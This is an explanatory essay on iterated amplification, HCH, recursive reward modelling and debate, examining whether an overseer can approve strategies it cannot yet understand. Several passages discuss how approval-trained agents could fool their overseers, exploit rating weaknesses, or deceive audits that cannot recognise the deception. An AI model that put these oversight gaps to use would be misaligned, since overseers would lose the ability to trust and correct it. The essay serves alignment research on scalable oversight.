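# Circularity in iterated amplification: can an overseer approve a training strategy before it exists?

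## What are amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate?

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are proposals for training AI systems to do work that people cannot judge on their own. In each, a person decides what counts as good work, with help from AI systems. The proposals are part of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its users intend. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main papers in 2018, but the oldest idea dates from posts written in December 2014 by Paul Christiano, who later became a researcher at OpenAI.

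### Where training signals run out

A machine learning system improves by adjusting to a training signal, which measures how well it is doing, such as the correct label for a photograph or the score in a game. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice somebody or something has to produce this signal. Machine learning theory mostly takes it for granted. A program can count the score in Go, but no such program exists for most useful tasks, so a person supplies the signal by demonstrating the task or judging the system's attempts.

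*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a person can contribute. People can sort photographs themselves, so a system can learn by copying them. Hardly anyone could control the joints of an oddly built robot well enough to make it do a backflip, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On still harder tasks, a person who sees the answer and an explanation cannot tell whether the answer is right, perhaps because the flaw is too subtle to notice.

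In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A system that learned economic policy by seeing how the economy grew over several years would learn very slowly. Developers therefore tend to use a measure that correlates with what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that pushes hard enough on that measure may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

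Suppose a legislature wants an AI system that can assess infrastructure bills. The current bill is 900 pages long and funds bridges, railways and power lines over twenty years. A staff analyst can check a clause or add up a column of figures, but cannot keep in mind everything that affects whether the bill is worth passing.

The analyst here is the *overseer*, the person whose judgements or demonstrations provide the training signal. The word also covers the analyst working with AI helpers. The *agent* is the AI system in training. A *strategy* is a way of doing the task that the agent comes to use. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines an agent's policy as a mapping from everything it has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Such a policy is a strategy, and so are a rule of thumb, a habit of breaking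 up questions in a certain way, and a learned model of how construction costs behave.

Finally, the *training procedure* is the data, objective and checks that developers use to make the next agent. An analyst might approve a procedure, such as training on forty years of old bills and testing on last year's, with no idea which strategies it will produce, so approving a procedure does not amount to approving a strategy.

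### Imitation and approval

An overseer can provide a training signal in two main ways. In *imitation training*, the analyst writes an assessment of a bill, and training pushes the agent towards producing the same assessment. In *approval training*, the agent writes the assessment and the analyst rates it, and training pushes the agent towards assessments that earn higher ratings. Christiano's first post of December 2014 described a pure case of approval training. His agent estimates how the overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

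Leike and colleagues argue that an agent trained by imitation will not usually end up far better than the user, because the user has to know roughly what the best behaviour looks like in order to teach it. Training on the user's approval looks more promising. Their whole approach assumes that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. They admit exceptions, such as the yes-or-no question "should this bill pass?", which is about as hard to mark as it is to answer. But if the user also asks for an explanation, the assumption holds again, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

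Approval rewards whatever looks good to the overseer. Hubinger (2020) warns in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that this gives a model a direct incentive to fool the human into approving. An overseer who does not understand a strategy cannot demonstrate it for a model to imitate, and may reward it for the wrong reasons when rating it.

### Iterated amplification

Later in December 2014, Christiano added the idea that the overseer can ask the agent for help while rating its work, so the overseer gets better as the agent does. Everything else builds on this idea. In October 2018, *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collected the early posts into a sequence, and Christiano's paper with Shlegeris and Amodei gave the method its notation.

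*Amplification* lets a human, H, consult several copies of the current agent, X. H and the copies working together form a system called Amplify^H(X). Suppose the question Q is whether the infrastructure bill is worth passing. H first asks a copy of X whether the bridge programme will cost what its sponsors claim. After reading the reply, H asks another copy who pays if the railway cannot repay its bonds, and then whether the procurement rules in one chapter raise the price of the power lines in another. After a fixed number k of subquestions, H writes an answer, A, to Q, and A is the output of Amplify^H(X).

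In the next step, *distillation*, X trains on pairs of questions and answers (Q, A) until it can produce something like A directly, without H or any subquestions. The improved X then replaces the old helpers, and H can deal with questions that were too hard before.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, amplification and distillation run simultaneously throughout training. Because an analyst's time is expensive, they also train a second model, H', to predict which subquestions the analyst H would ask and how H would combine the answers. Amplify^H'(X), which uses H' in place of H, generates the question-answer pairs from which X learns. Christiano and colleagues expect H' to need much less data than a model of the whole task would, because H' only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers.

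X starts out answering at random, which doesn't help H, so H can answer only questions H could answer alone, such as whether clause 14 caps spending. X learns to copy those answers. H can then ask X about a dozen clauses at once and use the answers to work out what a whole chapter costs. X learns to do that too, and the process repeats with broader questions until they cover the whole bill. At each stage, Amplify^H(X) is only modestly smarter than X, and X is trained to match it.

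H never has to read all 900 pages. H can look at small parts of the text where necessary and split each question into others that depend on less and less of it. The method therefore depends heavily on this splitting. OpenAI assumes that a person given a piece of the task can identify its smaller components, and that a person can do very small instances of the task unaided. The training questions must also cover every subquestion H is likely to ask, including many that nobody would care about for their own sake.

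*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explainer of the method, compares amplification to the way a chief executive works, since a person who can delegate gets vastly more done in a day than the same person alone. Human decisions also direct the delegation, so amplification need not be a fixed procedure that someone writes once and applies repeatedly.

But the comparison fails in one respect, because a company keeps its departments while distillation discards the hierarchy. X learns to match the answers, and Christiano and colleagues say it may reach them in a totally different way from H, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They want to allow this because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering them together. Their experiments used only toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H.

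### HCH and max-HCH

Now imagine that distillation is perfect and that the loop has run for ever. Each helper answers exactly as H would answer with helpers of the same kind. Christiano defined this ideal in January 2016 and called it HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH":

- HCH(Q) = the answer that H gives to Q when H can put further questions to HCH.

For the infrastructure bill, this means that an analyst consults a copy of the analyst about the railway, that copy consults another about passenger numbers, and so on down to a copy who checks a single figure. Hubinger describes HCH as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. He writes Amp(M) for a human answering a question with access to a model M. If developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), he explains, the process tends towards HCH, but it would get there only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

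So nobody can build HCH, but Christiano valued it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement, roughly what they would conclude with far more thought than one life allows. Researchers can also use it to ask whether the tree of humans would give good answers before asking how closely a real system could approximate that tree.

In *max-HCH* a search takes the place of imitation:

- max-HCH(Q) = the answer to Q that H would rate highest, when H can consult max-HCH while rating.

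The system searches possible assessments of the bill for the one that would most impress the analyst. The analyst can question that assessment by asking about the bridge costs or the bonds. But the replies come from the same kind of search, which picks each one because an analyst with similar help would rate it highly.

Christiano guessed in 2016 that max-HCH could probably match the full ability of the learning algorithm inside it, and that a version of HCH that works by prediction probably could not. Hubinger sees the same attraction, because if people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them, a search may find considerations that no human in the tree would have thought of. He also finds it much harder to say whether the result would be safe. When developers train M to win the approval of Amp(M), the limit is in general a tree of humans interspersed with models trained this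 way, and a safety guarantee would have to cover what all of those models do. The one exception is when H's rating simply measures how close an answer is to what H would have said before seeing it, in which case approval training leads back to HCH.

### Recursive reward modelling

DeepMind's proposal of November 2018 builds on ordinary *reward modelling*. In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, and a second model (the reward model) learns from it to predict what the user wants. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to earn a high score from the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. The user need not know which of the agent's many actions led to a good outcome, because the agent has to work that out.

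An analyst cannot give useful feedback on a 900-page bill unaided, so recursive reward modelling trains agents to help with the evaluation. Developers first train an agent A₁ on a task that the analyst can evaluate alone, such as summarising a chapter or checking a cost table against its appendix. Next they train A₂ to assess whole bills, and the analyst uses A₁'s summaries and checks to rate its assessments. A₃ might then learn to draft bills, with A₂ helping the analyst evaluate the drafts. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the recursion can scale only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being evaluated.

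The user's evaluation also has to be complete. If nobody checks whether A₃'s drafts provide for maintenance, A₃ may write bills that fund new bridges but not their upkeep. One remedy in the paper is to have one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another point out what is missing. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes by one helper grow into larger mistakes in later agents. If developers could keep such errors within bounds, and if reward modelling yields aligned agents at each step, one could argue by induction, from each agent to the next, that the whole series is safe.

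As k rises, the user does less of the work and leaves more of the detail to systems they have come to trust. The paper classes the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of supervised or imitation learning. In the terms used above, it is approval training with an amplified overseer.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a rather different scheme, in May 2018. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents are trained to win.

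Say the question is again whether the bill should pass. The first agent answers yes and the second answers no, arguing that the railway will never earn enough to repay its bonds. That sounds decisive to a judge who knows nothing else. The first agent replies that the treasury guarantees the bonds. The second quotes a clause that ends the guarantee after five years, while the bonds run for twenty. If the first agent has no reply, it loses, and the judge has had to understand only one clause, not the 900 pages around it.

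The debate leaves out the bridges, the power lines and most of what anyone could say about the bill. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints as an enormous tree, and one debate as a single path through it. The path is evidence about the whole tree only because each side had a strong incentive to choose the arguments that would hurt its opponent most. They compare debate to Go, where a novice who could not assess a professional's move can still watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

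Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this claim empirical, something to test in each setting. If it holds, they hope training will settle at a point where both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The evidence must also be genuine. An agent can show the judge part of a long document, but the scheme fails if the agent can invent the passage it quotes. After training, users can skip the debate and take the agent's opening answer.

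Debate and amplification both break a large question into smaller ones. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion, whereas in debate, as Christiano and colleagues note, the answers come from agents rewarded in training for defending a particular answer to the main question. Debate's inventors have some hope, based on an analogy with complexity theory, that a judge could use debate to supervise agents far more capable than the judge.

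In all of these schemes, the overseer can safely reward only strategies it can endorse. But it may not be able to understand a strategy without help from an agent that training has not yet produced. Can the overseer approve such a strategy before that agent exists? If not, is there something else it can safely approve instead?

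## What exactly is circular?

The overseer and the agent depend on each other in three ways. First, the overseer's judgements define what the agent should do, but the overseer consults the agent before making them. Second, the overseer needs a good agent to judge well, but those judgements are meant to produce the good agent. Third, to understand why a strategy is good, the overseer may need help from a better agent than any that exists so far.

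Someone who calls amplification circular could be objecting to its definition, to how it starts, or to how an overseer can approve a strategy they cannot follow. A carefully built recursion addresses the first problem, and building agents one after another addresses the second. Neither helps much with the third, the *endorsement problem*, which is the harmful one.

### Defining the agent's target

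Christiano's approval-trained agent predicts how the overseer would rate an action if the agent stopped to ask before taking it. Christiano noticed that he had to add almost nothing to this rule to let the overseer ask the agent for help.

Suppose the agent is assessing the infrastructure bill and proposes a paragraph about the railway's debts. Before rating the paragraph, the analyst asks the agent who guarantees the bonds. The agent's reply is also an action, so the analyst could rate it with the agent's help, which would consist of more replies. The single rule that the analyst rates each action with the agent's help therefore defines an infinite regress before the agent has taken its first action.

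Developers ask the analyst to rate a random sample of the agent's proposals, then train a model to predict the ratings, so nobody has to carry out the regress. The analyst can consult the agent when rating each proposal. Christiano expected the agent and overseer to keep improving together until the available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limited the agent.

A definition that refers to itself can be perfectly sound. The factorial of a whole number is one familiar case:

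- 1! = 1
- n! = n × (n − 1)!

To work out 4! you need 3!, which requires 2!, which requires 1!, which is 1. The definition works because each step leads to a smaller number and 1! is defined without using another factorial.

HCH, the idealised tree of humans consulting copies of themselves, has neither feature built in. Commenting on *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), Christiano's repost of the definition on the forum LessWrong, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the real human answers a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy must do the same, and so must the copy's copy. If the real human doesn't ask, the machine is never used.

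Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that it depends on the human's habits. A human who passes every question on unchanged creates an endless chain of copies, none of whom does any work. But a human can also answer whatever they can and split up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, for example, they might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three more. Eventually a copy receives a lemma they can prove without help, and the copies pass the proofs back up the chain. Kennaway concluded that the human must ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one they were given, with "smaller" defined so that questions can't keep getting smaller forever.

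### When two answers are equally stable

If the questions don't shrink, the definition of HCH can fit more than one answer. Let P be the claim that the treasury guarantees the railway's bonds. Suppose that an analyst who has to say whether P is true always asks a copy and repeats its answer, and that the copy does the same. If HCH's answer is "yes", the analyst hears "yes" and says "yes", as the definition requires. The answer "no" meets the definition in the same way.

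Both answers are *fixed points*, meaning that if either one goes into the process, the same answer comes out. The definition doesn't favour either answer, and the treasury's actual guarantee has no effect because nobody in the tree looks it up. If an analyst instead always contradicted the copy, neither "yes" nor "no" would be stable, and a training loop would swing between them.

The commenter cousin_it suggested stranger cases. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, or everyone in the tree might be sure both that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition allows a whole class of solutions, even if the human is specified exactly. He said that if some of these solutions are bad, somebody has to rule them out, and he wouldn't count on a method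 finding the right one on its own.

Limiting the depth of the tree removes the ambiguity:

- HCH₀(Q) = the answer H gives to Q alone.
- HCHₙ(Q) = the answer H gives to Q when H can consult HCHₙ₋₁.

HCH₀ has a fixed answer to each question, or a fixed set of probabilities over answers if the human's answers vary. These determine HCH₁'s answers, which determine HCH₂'s, and so on. If an analyst passes P down a tree of depth 10, and each copy does the same, P eventually reaches a copy with nobody to ask, and that copy's answer becomes the answer to P.

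The answer may still be wrong. The copy at the bottom could be guessing, and by the time its guess reaches the top, it looks as though ten other copies had confirmed it. Longer loops are harder to spot because each copy sees only the question it was given and doesn't know that the same one came up two levels above. One copy, asked whether the railway can repay its bonds, asks whether its income will cover the payments. The next reads this as a question about solvency and asks whether the railway can repay its bonds. A deeper tree only lets them repeat the loop more times.

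Vaniver proposed sending the whole chain of earlier questions down with each new one, or at least a count of how often people have divided it already. A copy could also reply that it had made no progress. (In debate, an opponent can point the loop out.)

A depth limit also restricts what the tree can do. Cousin_it asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels in total, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, for about 1.1 billion days of thought. Christiano tentatively guessed that such a tree could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if its members could pass one another references to material without copying it out. He added that most people are less optimistic. Cousin_it wondered how anyone in the tree would make progress, since one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

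Real training doesn't separate the levels as neatly as HCH₀, HCH₁ and HCH₂ do, because one neural network answers for every copy in the tree. If that network starts out saying "yes" to P, an analyst who repeats its answer will train it to keep saying "yes". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use AI models that predict what people would write, argues that imitative amplification should in theory have only one fixed point if every subquestion is a strict reduction of the question above it. It also notes that people may not always manage strict reductions and that real training stops at some finite depth, so several fixed points may be possible. The early models' predictions would then largely determine which one training reaches. If those models leaned towards whichever outcome made the world easiest to predict, the result could be highly unsafe.

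Asking the agent the same question one has to answer isn't always a mistake. Christiano and colleagues did it on purpose in an experiment where the agent had to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. One question the agent had to learn to answer was which point comes first after the start. A hand-written program stood in for the human and began by asking the agent this question. It then got a second suggestion, either by asking the agent again or by choosing at random a point that the start links to. It checked whether each suggestion was one link away from the start. If both were, it asked the agent how far each was from the destination and returned the closer one.

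Here the program adds something from outside the agent on every pass. It can draw a new candidate at random, and it reads the links directly from the network. So if the agent's distances are roughly right, the program replaces a wrong first step once it finds a better one. The agent learned this task almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. In the example of P, the analyst never brings in anything from outside, so nothing exposes an error.

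The same experiments used two further precautions. The program could return a question mark instead of an answer when the agent's replies contradicted each other or settled nothing. The agent consulted during training was an average of its versions over roughly the last thousand training batches, rather than the latest version. Early tests suggested that this averaging made training more stable. Both measures make the agent less likely to learn from its own temporary errors, but neither would let an analyst determine whether P is true.

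### Getting started with a bad helper

The overseer needs a capable agent, and the agent becomes capable by learning from the overseer. The word "agent" refers here to two systems that exist at different times, so there is no deadlock. The analyst trains agent 1 with no useful help, agent 2 with help from agent 1, and agent 3 with help from agent 2. Programmers do something similar when they write a compiler, the program that turns their code into machine instructions, in the language it is meant to compile. They use an older tool to build the first version, and each version can then build the next.

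Christiano and colleagues tested this on a shuffling task. The agent sees a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and must predict where one item ends up after the shuffle is repeated several times. A program that stands in for the human can look up the effect of a single shuffle. For several shuffles, it queries the agent for the item's position after half of them, then for where an item in that position lands after the same number again. If the total is odd, it also looks up the effect of one more shuffle.

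For 2 or 3 shuffles, the program needs no help, so its answers quickly become almost perfect and the agent learns to copy them. For 4 to 7, the program relies on what the agent has learned about 2 and 3. The same pattern continues for 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. When accuracy is plotted separately for each range, the curves rise in that order.

Each step loses a little accuracy. The agent is never quite as accurate as the program and agent together, because it learns by imitating them. The program and agent together are slightly less accurate than the agent was one level down, because they need several correct replies to get one correct answer. If an agent were right 99% of the time and the program needed two independent replies, both replies would be right about 98% of the time. Accuracy also fell whenever the researchers made the shuffles larger, which they did each time the agent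 reached 85% on its training answers.

The process needs someone who can answer the smallest questions unaided, and an overseer who does better with several copies of the agent than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the help needn't be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next agent still has something to learn. An overseer who got no benefit from the copies would be stuck, but because of poor collaboration rather than circularity.

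However, an agent trained to predict the amplified overseer might learn to predict the end result of the whole process and use that prediction to answer early questions, so predictions about a later stage could affect an earlier one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives some reason to think this is harmless. The developers would have reached the result of amplification anyway, so an agent that predicts it correctly should only make training faster.

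The agent's prediction can cause two problems. First, the agent may predict something other than the right process, such as a hostile superintelligence pretending to take part in amplification. Later agents that try to predict the outcome would then have to take that prediction into account, and the error could spread through the entire process. Second, even a prediction about the right process can change the outcome, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one. The agents may then settle on a fixed point that they wouldn't have reached by working upwards from the small questions. Developers would have to watch for both problems, but they could still start with an unaided person and a useless helper.

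### Approving what the overseer cannot follow

Suppose every question gets smaller each time it is passed down, and every agent learns from an overseer whose helpers already exist. Training can still find a strategy that the analyst does not understand, even with all the help available.

Suppose the agent reviewing the infrastructure bill recommends building the northern section of the railway first. In records of past projects, those scheduled this way have tended to come in under budget. The reason, if there is a good one, involves how contractors, lenders and local councils respond to one another over several years. The analyst asks the current helpers about it but doesn't get a useful answer. Should the recommendation get a high rating?

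Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested the cautious answer in a comment on one of Christiano's posts. He asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they don't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer at first, but Dai thought that acceptable because one could amplify the agent later.

Christiano replied with an example in which X stands for an action, no longer for the agent. Experience shows that taking X has good results, but it is quite hard to discover why. An overseer who allows only actions that are good for reasons they understand cannot allow X. If the reasoning is complicated, amplification may not help until the agent is much more capable. By then there will be a more sophisticated action, Y, whose good results only a still more capable agent could understand.

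So "later" does arrive for X, but Y arrives with it. Christiano suspected that such cases matter a great deal, because he found it plausible that people rely on regularities of this kind when they behave intelligently. He has made the same point using the example of a particle accelerator. If an AI system proposes a design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics, the engineers can either approve it and see what happens, or refuse and give up many of the things the system could have done for them.

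Dai also asked whether the agent could explain its action as a hint to the overseer. Christiano saw two problems with this. First, the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and the agent proposing the action has no incentive to give one. This problem leads to the idea of debate. Second, an agent can learn complicated regularities from its training data, and hints may not be enough to show the overseer what it has learned. The agent recommending the northern section may have no chain of reasons to give, because its recommendation comes from the effect of thousands of old budgets on its parameters.

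People often approve plans with unforeseen bad effects, and Dai wondered why the overseer shouldn't rate each action as though it had been the overseer's own idea. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves generally understand why those decisions work. The exceptions are people who got lucky or ran a very powerful search, and he found powerful searches worrying for this reason. Training is such a search, and it selects actions because they earn high ratings, so any action the overseer sees has already been selected for looking good to the overseer.

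The same goes for ordinary plans. A schedule picked from a million candidates for its appeal deserves more suspicion than an identical one drawn up by a colleague.

### A toy model of X and Y

A simple numerical model, made up for illustration and not taken from Christiano or Dai, makes the timing easier to see. Each strategy has a depth, the number of steps somebody would have to follow to see why it is good. An agent of skill k uses strategies up to depth k. With that agent's help, the overseer can follow justifications up to depth k + e. Training finds strategies up to depth k + g. If the overseer approves only strategies whose justifications they can follow, the agent's skill rises each round by the smaller of e and g.

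Let k = 3, e = 1 and g = 2. In round 1, the overseer can follow k + e = 4 steps. Training finds a strategy X of depth k + g = 5, and the overseer rejects it. The agent still learns the strategies of depth 4, so k rises to 4. In round 2 the overseer can follow five steps and accepts X, but training now also finds Y, which has depth 6, and the overseer rejects it. Under a permissive developer, who accepts whatever works, the agent gains two steps of skill every round instead of one.

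| Round | Cautious developer's agent at the start | Overseer can follow | Training finds | Permissive developer's agent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 (X) | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 (Y) | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The cautious developer can eventually reach any given strategy. It gets X one round late and Y one round after Y appears. But the gap between the two developers' agents grows by g − e each round, and after ten rounds the agents stand at 13 and 23. A developer with no rivals might be willing to wait, but Christiano wants amplification to be competitive, meaning that a safe system should cost little more and perform little worse than an unsafe one built by similar means. On these numbers, amplification does not meet that standard.

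The outcome depends on whether e is smaller than g. If amplification extends the overseer's understanding at least as fast as training finds new strategies, the overseer never has to refuse a strategy for lack of understanding, and Dai's plan works. If e is zero, the agent stays at 3 and X is lost for good. Developers could try to raise e by giving the overseer more helpers and more time, though evaluation would then take more resources. They could also slow training until g is 1. The overseer would no longer see strategies they had to refuse, but the agent would still gain only one step per round, and the permissive developer would pull ahead as before.

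The model is too favorable to the cautious developer in two respects. First, it assumes that every strategy has a finite depth. A strategy that rests on many entangled statistical regularities may have no step-by-step justification, in which case no number of rounds will bring it within the overseer's reach. Second, it assumes that overseers can tell which strategies they understand. Christiano told Dai that he wasn't sure what it would mean to accept only strategies the overseer understands. Any action has many consequences, only some of which we understand, and we can't rule out consequences we have never thought of. For example, the analyst may follow every step of the case for the northern section and still miss the one clause that makes it a disaster.

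The permissive developer instead risks approving a strategy that only looks good. Dai asked why the overseer couldn't observe that X works and approve it on that basis. Christiano answered that if we accept "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something we don't, such as why the outcome wasn't as good as it looked. In the model, the permissive developer could go back and examine X in round 2, because an overseer helped by an agent of skill 5 can follow six steps. But that agent got its skill by learning X. If X was a way of looking good, the overseer would be asking a helper trained to look good whether anything was wrong with X.

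Towards the end of the exchange, Christiano said that some of the confusion came from his switching between two arguments. One was that an agent would fall behind if its overseer refused whatever they couldn't understand. The other was that the obvious remedy, rewarding whatever seems to work, might make the agent unsafe. An overseer who has to decide about X today, with today's helpers, can either give up what X offers or trust a strategy that nobody has been able to examine.

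## Why not simply run the overseer?

An overseer who can tell whether the railway's northern section should come first must understand the infrastructure bill rather well. The analyst could therefore put the question to the helpers, write the assessment and hand it to the legislature without training an agent. The usual reason for training one is that running the overseer takes more resources, and this is a good reason. But an agent trained for approval may also find strategies that the overseer would never have produced, so the legislature could receive a different assessment from the agent than from the overseer.

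### What the tree costs

Suppose the analyst splits the question of whether the bill is worth passing into 10 subquestions, each helper splits its own question into 10 more, and this continues for six rounds of splitting. The bottom level then has one million questions, and the whole tree has 1,111,111. At an hour per question and 2,000 working hours a year, a single assessment takes more than 550 years of work, while a distilled agent answers in one run.

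Training doesn't require the full tree either. Each round of amplification and distillation adds one level, so after six rounds the agent stands in for the whole tree, even though nobody has run more than one level at a time. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the agent approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of the human.

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to the agent and to the model that predicted the human's decisions. The agent trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them, for a total of about twice that of ordinary supervised learning. But the method would need far less of an expert's time, since the program standing in for the human handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas supervised learning needed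 tens of millions of correct answers. Real questions are much harder to split than these puzzles, and the researchers expect them to need many more examples.

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search, guided by a fast network's guess about which moves are promising. Training moves that guess towards what the search chose, and a better guess makes the next search stronger. In amplification, the overseer decides what counts as good, instead of the rules of a game.

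### The one-tenth rule

Approval training also has a running cost, because the overseer has to rate what the agent does. Wei Dai asked Christiano how his scheme could compete if its overseer cost more to run than other developers' reward functions. Christiano replied that this is fine as long as the ratings are rare enough. If the overseer costs 10 times as much to run as the policy, developers must consult it on fewer than a tenth of the policy's runs.

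Suppose one run of the policy takes 1 unit of compute, one rating takes c units, and the overseer rates a fraction f of the agent's actions. Training then takes an average of 1 + cf units per action. With c = 10, that is 11 units if the overseer rates every action, 2 if it rates one in ten, and 1.1 if it rates one in a hundred. An overseer that uses a million times as much compute as the policy could rate one action in a million, and the average would still be 2. But the agent would have to learn a great deal from very few ratings, and whether such training can keep up with ordinary reinforcement learning is an empirical question, which Dai also raised.

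Rare ratings might still keep an agent honest. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano accepted as a reasonable account of his views, compares them to tax audits. The amplified overseer examines a few of the agent's actions at random, in great depth, and severely punishes any attempt to deceive. If successful deception earns the agent a reward of 1 and the overseer audits one action in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 99 for deception to have a negative expected reward. If an audit recognises only half of the deceptions it examines, the penalty must exceed 199. If the overseer can't follow the strategy well enough to recognise any deception, no penalty is large enough.

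### An agent that is not the overseer

Under imitation, the agent is meant to be a substitute for the overseer that takes fewer resources to run. Under approval training, the agent can find actions the overseer might not have thought of. The search that produced the northern-section recommendation could try thousands of schedules and keep the one with the highest rating. An analyst with every available helper might never have thought of that schedule, even with more time.

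The same difference separates HCH from max-HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH* points out that when a real algorithm has to do the predicting or searching, neither can be more capable than that algorithm. A predictor might spot patterns in construction budgets that no analyst would notice, but HCH uses that ability only to predict what analysts would say. Max-HCH uses all of its algorithm's ability to find an answer that scores well.

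A good approximation of HCH can go wrong in roughly the same ways as a very large committee. People can misread a clause, pass on a bad argument or follow instructions whose purpose they have forgotten. Max-HCH adds a search for whatever pleases the rater, and the rater's helpers come from that same search. Christiano thought it safer to search for outputs that plain HCH would score highly, since the scores would then come from people and not from further searches. However, nobody can run HCH to get those scores, so conventional methods have nothing to train on.

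William Saunders, who worked on amplification at the research organisation Ought, doubted that HCH and max-HCH differ so much. Nothing in the definition of HCH stops an analyst from asking a million copies to rate a million schedules and then returning the highest-rated one. A tree of humans who do this runs the same search as max-HCH. Developers could forbid it, but Saunders expected that writing such a rule without crippling the system might take much more alignment work. He also worried that many problems can't be solved without such a search. Hubinger answered that carefully instructed humans are more likely to make HCH uncompetitive than unsafe. I take him to be conceding that the difficulty lies in keeping HCH competitive, without resolving it.

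### What imitation gives up

Imitation avoids most of the endorsement problem because the agent tries only to do what the overseer would do, and overseers generally have reasons for what they do. In the toy model of X and Y, an imitator gains e steps of skill per round, and the overseer never has to approve strategies it can't understand. Some of the problem remains, because the agent may reach the overseer's answers by methods that nobody has examined.

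In March 2018, Christiano described the kind of system that a safe agent would have to compete with. It consists of three models that developers train together. The first predicts what the system will observe after each action. The second predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations. The third, trained much as Go programs are, searches long sequences of actions for those with the highest predicted scores. Christiano expected that, with very powerful networks, such a system could decisively outcompete people. He also expected it to be unsafe, because it searches for whatever appears good to the people scoring it. He used it as a benchmark because the further a safe system falls short of it, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety. An imitator does not do this search, which is the source of the danger and of much of the system's power.

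Imitation can fail even at tasks the agent can do. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over while adding the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but takes 10 seconds. It can also knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but by many natural measures the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person fails in 5% of trials and never stacks slowly. One standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's, is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever stacks slowly. Reversing the comparison doesn't help, because the robot can never match the person's 3-second stacking and the divergence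 is infinite whatever the robot does.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the human do the task in a way the agent can copy. An evaluator, Eva, sees one attempt by the human, Hugh, and one by the agent, Arthur, and guesses which is which. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he might learn to stack the blocks in 10 seconds. Nobody in the game searches for high ratings or for any effect on the world.

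Arthur can learn only the tasks in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, those that both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. The intersection may be much weaker than either player, so developers would still need repeated amplification to reach Arthur's full ability.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

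Dai asked Christiano why amplification should use reinforcement learning at all. Developers usually choose it because they have nobody to demonstrate the task, because ratings cost less than demonstrations, or because they want the agent to surpass its teacher. An amplified overseer seems to remove these reasons, since it can demonstrate the task at the level developers want the next agent to reach.

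Dai later found an answer in *Against mimicry*. Amplification keeps making the overseer more capable, and at some point the agent can no longer reproduce what the overseer does. The agent is then like the robot with the blocks, and its closest imitation may be a bad one. A rating can reward the agent for doing the best it can. Dai suggested the overseer might instead simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, raising the difficulty until the agent stops learning and then backing off. This resembles Hugh's job in the game with Eva.

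Christiano also worried that if the overseer has a weakness, such as a form of words that reliably gets a high rating, reinforcement learning with enough computing power will find and use it. He suggested keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to an attempted imitation, or using the game with Eva. But he thought developers would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because searching many actions for the one with the best predicted rating is a good algorithm, and he wanted agents to be able to use it after training as well.

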